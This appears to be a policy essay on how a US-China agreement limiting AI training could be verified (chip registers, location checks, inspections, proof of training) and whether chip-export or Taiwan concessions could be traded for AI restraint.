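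*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how easily a country could hide this many chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for about 60 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations. But "unaccounted for" only means that researchers using public sources could not identify an owner. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary companies' server rooms, and no single government controls them all.

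Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the case involved $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology. If all of that was spent on eight-chip servers at an assumed $300,000 each, it would buy about 67,000 chips, enough for four runs, but the buyers may have scattered them among many sites.

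Investigators can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling towers or chiller plants look out of place on a building that small. Joshua Clymer's program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample, and the four it missed were all smaller.

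Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements with strict training limits of 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table applies the same 90-day calculation to that range, assuming one kilowatt per chip.

| Limit on operations | Chips needed | Power | How easily others could find the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 160 | 0.16 MW | Very hard; the chips fit in two shipping containers |
| 10²⁵ | 1,600 | 1.6 MW | Hard; the cooling looks like a hospital's or supermarket's |
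| 10²⁶ | 16,000 | 16 MW | Usually possible, unless the owner hides it |
| 10²⁷ | 160,000 | 160 MW | Difficult to hide |

A determined government could hide more chips than the table suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that developers will be able to train a model across distant sites with little loss of efficiency. Sixteen sites of 1,000 chips could then do almost as much work as one site of 16,000, and each would look unremarkable. But intelligence agencies may be able to find sites that researchers using public sources cannot.

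A limit on operations is also only a proxy for a limit on danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses one because researchers do not yet understand safety well enough to write a better rule. Some dangerous work needs far fewer chips than training does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that running an existing model takes relatively few chips, so a ban on certain kinds of research would require monitoring virtually every relevant cluster.

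### Chip registers and location checks

The simplest way to count new chips is to start at the factory. A register would record each chip's serial number there, and every seller would report the next owner and address until the chip reached a declared data centre. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, only three firms make the memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes tracking new chips feasible.

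The United States has no register of where AI chips are. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security holds licence applications and export filings, but these list past shipments, not where the chips are now. A register started today would miss the millions of chips already sold, unless their owners declared them.

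Location checks would show whether a chip is at its registered location. Many advanced chips contain a unique secret key, which lets them sign replies that no other machine can forge. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

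Location checks based on a chip's response time can be evaded. The owner can add delay to make the chip's position less certain. If the checker assumes ordinary internet speeds, a fast private line can make a distant chip look closer than it is. An attacker who took over one of the timing servers could forge the measurements. Chips that are switched off or in transit don't respond.

Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is very little for an industry of this size.

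Another proposal is a cruder check that needs no signals. The authorities would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A chip already smuggled to another country would be unlikely to arrive in time. China would presumably want the right to check American chips in the same way.

### On-site inspection

Inspectors can visit a data centre, compare the chips' serial numbers with the register and test some of the chips. They don't need to test every chip. If a company had secretly replaced 5 per cent of its chips with dummies, inspectors who tested 60 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If it had replaced only 1 per cent, they would need to test about 300 for the same chance.

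*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable now, although they are labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. The Super Micro case shows how inspectors could be misled. According to the indictment, the defendants filled a site with non-working replica servers, attached the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and had one of their own pose as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment runs and examine labels for tampering.

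Inspections also need to be a surprise. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, lists "periodic" audits as one way to secure exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits don't have to be random, and that owners who know the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand.

### Records of computing jobs

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out how the chips are being used. An operator could keep a log of every job, but inspectors would need some way to know that the log was accurate and complete.

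One way to verify an agreement is to monitor data centres' cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to record the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. Another is to measure electricity use. Inspectors would use the power the chips drew to estimate how much computing they could have done, then check that the declared jobs added up to that amount.

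Measurement error makes it possible to cheat undetected. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for its computing only to within 5 per cent. The operator could divert the equivalent of 5,000 chips to a secret run without raising suspicion, and complete 10²⁶ operations in less than ten months.

### Proofs that reveal little else

Checking a log properly requires seeing the data, code and models that a developer wants to keep from competitors. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between verification and secrecy in arms control. A technique called proof of training is meant to reduce the trade-off.

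1. The developer declares its training data, code and settings, and saves copies of the model at intervals during the run.
2. For each copy it hands over a cryptographic commitment, a short string that reveals nothing about the model but that the developer can't later match to a different one.
3. After the run, inspectors choose some of the intervals at random. The developer loads the saved copies and data into a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected.
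4. Computers there repeat the chosen intervals and check that the results match. Only a pass or a fail leaves the building.

If the run had 1,000 intervals and inspectors repeated 30, they would use about 3 per cent as much computing as the original run. They would have a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of noticing if the developer had falsified a tenth of the intervals.

The method has two major gaps. Repeating a calculation on AI chips can give slightly different results, so inspectors must allow for some difference, and a developer might use that allowance to hide something. The proof also shows only that the declared run happened as described. The developer could have trained a second model elsewhere, so inspectors would still need to search for hidden chips.

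Some chips already offer confidential computing, which can run an agreed program on private data without showing the data to either side. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried it in a pilot of confidential safety tests. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, and governments have more of these attackers than most organisations do.

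| Method | What it can show | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each new chip | Feasible now, but nobody has set one up | Misses chips sold earlier |
| Location checks | Roughly where a working chip is | Prototype | Private lines and switched-off chips |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are at a site | Ready | Labour, dummies, advance notice |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Ready above about 10 MW | Small or disguised sites |
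| Cable and power monitoring | What declared chips are doing | Needs development | Measurement error |
| Proof of training | That a declared run was honest | Research stage | Inexact repetition |
| Confidential computing | That a job obeyed a rule, without exposing it | On sale, but probably hackable | Trust in the chip's maker |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of cheating | Ready | Loyalty and fear |

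Baker and colleagues think that several largely independent methods, used together, could eventually give states confidence in an agreement. Harack and colleagues also think that rules on computing in data centres cannot be verified today, but they think this could change within five years. Both forecasts assume that governments or companies will pay to develop the methods.

An agreement reached sooner would have to be cruder. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, suggests that pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. It is much easier to see that a building has no power than to see what its chips are computing. But a shutdown would also stop the harmless work that pays for the data centres, so governments would have to be very frightened to agree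 to it.

### Location checks and the fear of backdoors

The same tools could help enforce export controls or verify an AI agreement, but so far American lawmakers have promoted them mainly to keep chips out of China.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion, such as location signals or audits, within a year of becoming law. On July 31, 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features, and claims that American technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

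The agency published no proof of a backdoor, and Beijing also had its own chip industry to promote. But the worry has some basis. Although a location check reveals little by itself, it requires the chip to answer messages from outside and run software that its American maker controls. Harack and colleagues write that nobody can examine the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China therefore can't fully rule out a hidden function in an American chip, and the United States would have the same problem with a Chinese one.

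According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft bill avoids language suggesting mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that would weaken a chip's security. That may not reassure Beijing, because four of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches. Both governments would control the switch under an agreement, but Beijing would expect Washington to control one in an exported chip.

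The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. If Foster is right, the remaining dispute is more about who would trust the tracking results than about whether the chips can be tracked.

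By December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The package would also ban sales of Nvidia Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Beijing had already denounced the plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Combining a tracking requirement with a sales ban in one law will make it harder to persuade Chinese officials that location checks are a neutral safety tool.

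Devices outside the chip might avoid some of this suspicion. A monitor on a network cable doesn't need the most advanced components, so the two countries could build it together in an older factory and take samples apart to check them. Harack and colleagues think developers might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside chips would take years to spread. They admit the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are still uncertain.

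### Would easing the controls help?

Relaxing the technology controls would remove one obstacle to an honest count of chips. An agreement would begin with each side declaring its chips, and a Chinese company that had bought smuggled ones would have to admit to evading American law. The company could then expect to be put on the Entity List, unless Washington promised not to punish such owners. The controls therefore encourage companies to hide chips that inspectors would later have to find.

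Legal sales leave records and reduce the demand for smuggled chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States might not need to ban sales to whole countries if it could check how buyers use exported chips.

US export controls may also make an agreement harder to verify by speeding up China's own chip production. Washington can count chips made by TSMC more easily than chips from Chinese factories, so a shift to Chinese production would eventually make China's stock of chips harder to measure from outside. But Beijing wants its own chip industry whatever Washington sells, so easing the controls might not slow its growth much.

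More chips in China would also make cheating faster. A run of 10²⁶ operations that takes 90 days on 16,000 chips takes about two weeks on 100,000. If Beijing withdrew from an agreement, or secretly diverted declared chips, Washington would have much less time to notice and respond. Beijing would face the same problem with American cheating, and the United States has far more chips than China. It would therefore have good reason to demand checks on American data centres that are at least as strict.

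Easing the controls would help verification most if the exported chips were registered and their use was checked in some way. Easing them without either measure could make verification harder. Settling the Taiwan dispute might make both sides more willing to admit inspectors, but it would not in itself reveal hidden chips.

The two countries need not settle either dispute before they start work on verification tools. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 24, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western scholars, examines what the two countries could verify together and where the limits lie. Engineers could test a cable monitor on a small cluster in a neutral country without either government giving up chips or accepting limits on its models.

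## Offers to trade chips or Taiwan policy for an AI agreement

Engineers can start on verification tools while the disputes over chips and Taiwan continue, but a limit on AI models also needs both governments to accept it. If one of these disputes makes Beijing unwilling, a US concession on it should lead China to accept some restraint on AI. Several American writers have proposed or attacked such trades. Washington has also tested part of the idea by letting China buy better chips, although it did not ask for limits on AI in return.

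### Chips for safety

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in January 2023. He told The Wire China that he changed his mind after eight days in China in 2026, when he had about 30 conversations about AI and people kept raising safety without being asked. He admits this was a small sample. His Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little wish to do anything but accelerate.

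Mallaby wants an AI version of the regime that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Both governments would review models before release, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and the most powerful models would no longer be open-weight. He argues that other countries would have to follow because none has an AI industry independent of both powers. If Beijing wanted a "sweetener", Washington could loosen or remove the chip controls. He would not give them up first, but he thinks they had left China only six months behind and so achieve little.

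Part of this trade would be unusually easy to check because publishing a model's weights is a public act. American officials could see a Chinese breach on the day it happened and test the model themselves. A ban on publishing dangerous models could therefore reach the fifth rung without anyone counting chips, though it would not stop either country from training such a model in secret.

The governments would still have to agree on which models are dangerous. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, told Mallaby that nuclear negotiators had an easier task because a weapon looks fundamentally different from a civilian reactor. Harmless and dangerous uses of AI are much harder to tell apart.

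Chinese companies would also bear most of the burden, because the leading American developers already mostly keep their models closed. That gives Washington a reason to offer something in return, and chips would reach some of the companies that lose out. Chinese authorities have discussed limits on overseas access to models with Alibaba and ByteDance, which are also approved buyers of Nvidia's H200.

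### Controls as leverage

Singer thinks Washington should reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises, as it did in 2024. He also thinks a grand bargain to calm the whole AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable.

McGuire argues that easing the controls would make a good agreement less likely. He sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen the controls and hope that China keeps its word. It could wait for a frightening event like the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which the superpowers signed their first hotline agreement and a partial nuclear test ban within a year. Or it could tighten the controls until the American lead, which he estimated in May at eight months, grows to 18 or 24 months.

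He prefers the last of these. If Beijing feared American AI enough, he reasons, it would accept limits on its own models in return for modest limits on American ones, and it would worry about being caught if it cheated. Bessent made a similar point in May, according to the news site Domino Theory, doubting that the two countries would be having "the same discussions" if China were far ahead. Anthropic has argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their releases and both governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so tighter controls would also help its business.

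The best evidence for McGuire's argument is that Beijing wanted to talk about Mythos, an American model that frightened it. But that fear also led to calls for a Chinese equivalent, and McGuire's plan depends on Beijing concluding that it can't build one.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objects that a strategy of publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They would threaten to throttle China to get a deal that slows both countries. Unlike McGuire's pressure, this threat offers Beijing an immediate reward for agreeing, because it would avoid being throttled.

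A bigger lead could also make Washington less interested in a deal. Trump is already reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its advantage, and he would have more to protect if that advantage doubled.

### What the H200 sales show

The H200 sales are the closest thing to a test of such a trade. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing each licence application for the chip instead of presuming it would refuse, according to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*. Laboratories in the United States had to test the chips first. Shipments to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's American sales, and each one carried a 25 per cent tariff. Trump described the return in cash terms, saying that "the United States is getting 25%" of the chips' dollar value, as quoted by Tech Policy Press. IAPS estimated that the tariff could raise about $6.75 billion.

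The sales show how much Beijing wants the chips, but they can't show whether it would trade restraint for them, because Washington asked for money instead. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) predicted the outcome within weeks of Trump's announcement, and argued that Washington had got little in return for chips China did not want.

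The figures get smaller at each stage from the first request to delivery. They come from different sources and cover slightly different products, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Stage | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Exporters asked Washington for permission to ship | 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips |
| Chinese companies reportedly ordered for 2026 | More than 2 million H200s |
| Washington licensed | 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips |
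| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 H200s |
| Beijing's reported ceiling on purchases | Fewer than 200,000 H200s |
| Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 25 | $2.4 billion worth |

Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that the licence figures come from records a congressional committee released in November. At an assumed $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $2.4 billion would pay for about 64,000 chips, a tenth of the number waiting in Hong Kong. That sum was about 2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter. Nvidia then stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

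Chinese companies wanted the chips but their government restricted their purchases, although Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders". In January Chinese customs officials said that H200s were "not permitted" to enter, and the government told technology companies to halt their orders, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. Beijing later allowed several large internet companies about 10,000 each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that by the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier.

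The Chinese government, not these companies, would have to approve any limits on AI. It has turned away most of the H200s offered for sale, so that chip, at least, no longer looks valuable enough to persuade it to limit its own AI industry.

### Why Beijing turned the chips away

Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) attributes the refusal partly to long-term industrial policy. China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years, even though this somewhat disadvantaged its own shoppers, until its UnionPay network could match them. Officials now seem ready to accept weaker AI models for a while to build a Chinese rival to Nvidia.

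The other main reason is that the US government keeps changing its policy on chip exports, as it did with the H20 in 2025. A Chinese developer that builds on American chips risks losing access to them just as they become essential.

Suppose, for illustration, that H200s would be worth 10 to China's AI companies, but Chinese chipmakers would lose 6 in sales to them. If Beijing were sure the supply would last, it would gain 4 overall and might accept AI limits that set it back by up to that much. If it saw an even chance that Washington would cut off the supply before the chips had brought any benefit, the expected benefit would be 5 and the loss still 6, so Beijing would refuse the chips even if Washington asked for nothing in return.

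Washington could raise the value of its offer by making it more dependable. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of exported chips to the performance of China's own, which would keep the American advantage steady. If the formula were published, Beijing would also know what to expect. But Washington's power to stop selling protects the United States if China breaks its side of a trade. Giving up more of that power would make the chips worth more to Beijing but leave Washington less able to respond to cheating.

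Beijing might offer more in return for other concessions. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan in China, over three times as much as H200 servers. Chinese companies also valued the overseas computing power that the November rule restricts, so Washington could offer to restore some of it. Chipmaking tools would best suit Beijing's aim of self-reliance, but they are also the riskiest to sell, because a factory can use them for years after relations worsen.

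### What a chip concession would cost Washington

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, estimates how much different policies would change the American lead in computing power. In its first scenario, Trump makes a deal with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers. In the second, Washington enforces strict controls and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives total American computing power in 2030 as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use.

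| China's own chip production | Washington trades access | Washington enforces strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

If American computing power were the same either way, a deal giving Chinese companies access to American chips would leave them with about 3.4 times as much computing power as strict controls would if China's own chip factories did badly, and about 1.7 times as much if they did well. Access is therefore most valuable to Beijing when Washington would give up the most by allowing it.

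The two governments' expectations also seem to make a deal harder. Beijing is counting on its own chip factories, so it has little reason to offer much for American chips. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind", so he has reason to believe that selling access would give away a great deal. When both sides are optimistic about their own positions, there may be no terms that both accept, as in Fearon's account of war.

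American politics makes such a trade even harder. Democrats swept the midterm elections in November, and MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, writes that the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive let a bipartisan consensus for tighter controls reassert itself. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "our national security was jeopardized", and the top Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked why the government had let Nvidia profit at the country's expense (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). With Congress also preparing to ban Blackwell sales, Trump could hardly promise Beijing a lasting supply of chips.

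*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a treaty that would restrict AI only when a network of AI safety institutes, including China's, judged that models were close to posing a global threat. Limits on computing power that applied equally to both countries would replace Washington's current unilateral controls, and chip sales would not serve as a reward. Equal limits would address China's complaint about containment better than selling it H200s would, but they would require chip counting and inspection that engineers have yet to make reliable.

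### Taiwan assurances

Beijing's largest demand on Taiwan is an end to US arms sales. It also wants American officials to say they "oppose" Taiwanese independence, rather than that they do not support it. Xi asked Biden for this change in 2023, according to US officials, and Biden refused.

A president could give Beijing part of what it wants without Congress. Congress can vote to block an arms sale, but it has no ready way to force one if the White House doesn't send the formal notification. Trump could keep delaying arms packages, shrink them, or change the official US wording on Taiwan in a speech.

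A promise to end arms sales to Taiwan would be much harder to keep. The Taiwan Relations Act would still apply unless Congress repealed it. One of Reagan's Six Assurances is that Washington had not agreed to set a date for ending the sales. Congress can also fund weapons itself, as it did in April 2024, when it set aside $2 billion. The next president could drop the promise, and Beijing would take that into account when deciding what to offer in return.

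Mallaby, Singer, McGuire and Thorbecke all discuss what Washington should offer or refuse to offer for AI cooperation, but none of them brings Taiwan into the argument. Trump called the held arms package for Taiwan a good negotiating chip without saying what he wanted in return. Some Republicans wanted to press Beijing by approving the package before the September summit. Observers thought Trump might be "miscalculating" if he tried this, according to The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal* (2026).

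Thorbecke gives a general reason to reject such a trade: "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips." She is writing about tariffs and chips, but the argument applies more strongly to Taiwan, because its 23 million people would suffer the consequences of a deal they had no part in.

The more common objection is that one concession invites further demands. Glaser and Munk criticize the arms hold along these lines. The counternarcotics bargain is a partial counterexample, since Beijing settled for less than it had asked for, but its grievance there was limited to the blacklisting of a police institute. Beijing wants control of Taiwan, so no smaller concession would settle the matter, and each one would make the next easier to request.

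A trade would also be harder for Washington to verify than for Beijing. Large arms sales are public, so Beijing would know at once if Washington broke its word. Washington might need months to discover a secret training run, and by then Taiwan would have gone without the weapons. If Washington made concessions on Taiwan in return for anything on AI, the safest choice would be something it could observe, such as regular meetings or a staffed incident channel. But Beijing could provide these so easily that Washington would be giving up too much for them.

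### Talks with no price attached

The alternative is to keep AI risk out of the bargaining. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to cover cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, and to exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Thorbecke wants each side to know enough about what the other fears, and how it is responding, that suspicion doesn't become an excuse to race. Even McGuire, who wants much tougher controls, thinks the dialogue should cover only safety.

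Singer would begin by sharing how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave. He would not share the prompts that extract sensitive data or specialist knowledge of biology. The Carnegie Endowment suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. For example, Washington should want even its adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. Where sharing a technique is too risky, the two sides could instead discuss general approaches to testing.

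This approach fits the record of 2026 fairly well. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the September summit launched the AI Dialogue but left disputes from Taiwan to technology competition unresolved. In mid-November MacCarthy predicted that Washington would tighten its chip controls without wrecking the dialogue. His prediction held at the Shenzhen meeting the following week, at least in the presidents' own talks.

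The table gives the highest rung that each approach could plausibly reach.

| Approach | Highest plausible rung | What would remain unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Looser chip controls in return for limits on releasing models | 5, for published models only | Secret training, the definition of a dangerous model, and Beijing's doubts about supply |
| Tighter controls now, a deal later | 1 to 3 for now; 5 if Beijing came to fear the gap | Verification, and Washington's reasons to limit itself |
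| Equal limits on computing power in place of US controls | 5 | Hidden chips, and agreement on when the limits begin |
| A longer hold on arms sales to Taiwan | 3 | Anything that limits AI models |
| A promise to end arms sales, or new wording on independence | 4; 5 only with reliable checks | Verification, Congress and the next president |
| Separate technical talks | 4 | Limits on development and open-weight models |

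Separate talks can go only as far as each government's own interests allow, and open-weight models are an example of that limit. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave open-source policy out of the talks to keep them manageable, but the criminals who worry Bessent could most easily get a powerful model by downloading one.

Mallaby expects China to restrict its own Mythos-class models at home, because they would threaten the stability of its internet. He worries that it might still let companies publish them abroad, where they would mostly disrupt Western systems. American experts could try to persuade their Chinese counterparts that such models would also hurt China, since criminals could download them and attack Chinese hospitals. If that failed, Washington would have to offer something, and most of the chips it has offered so far are still in Hong Kong.
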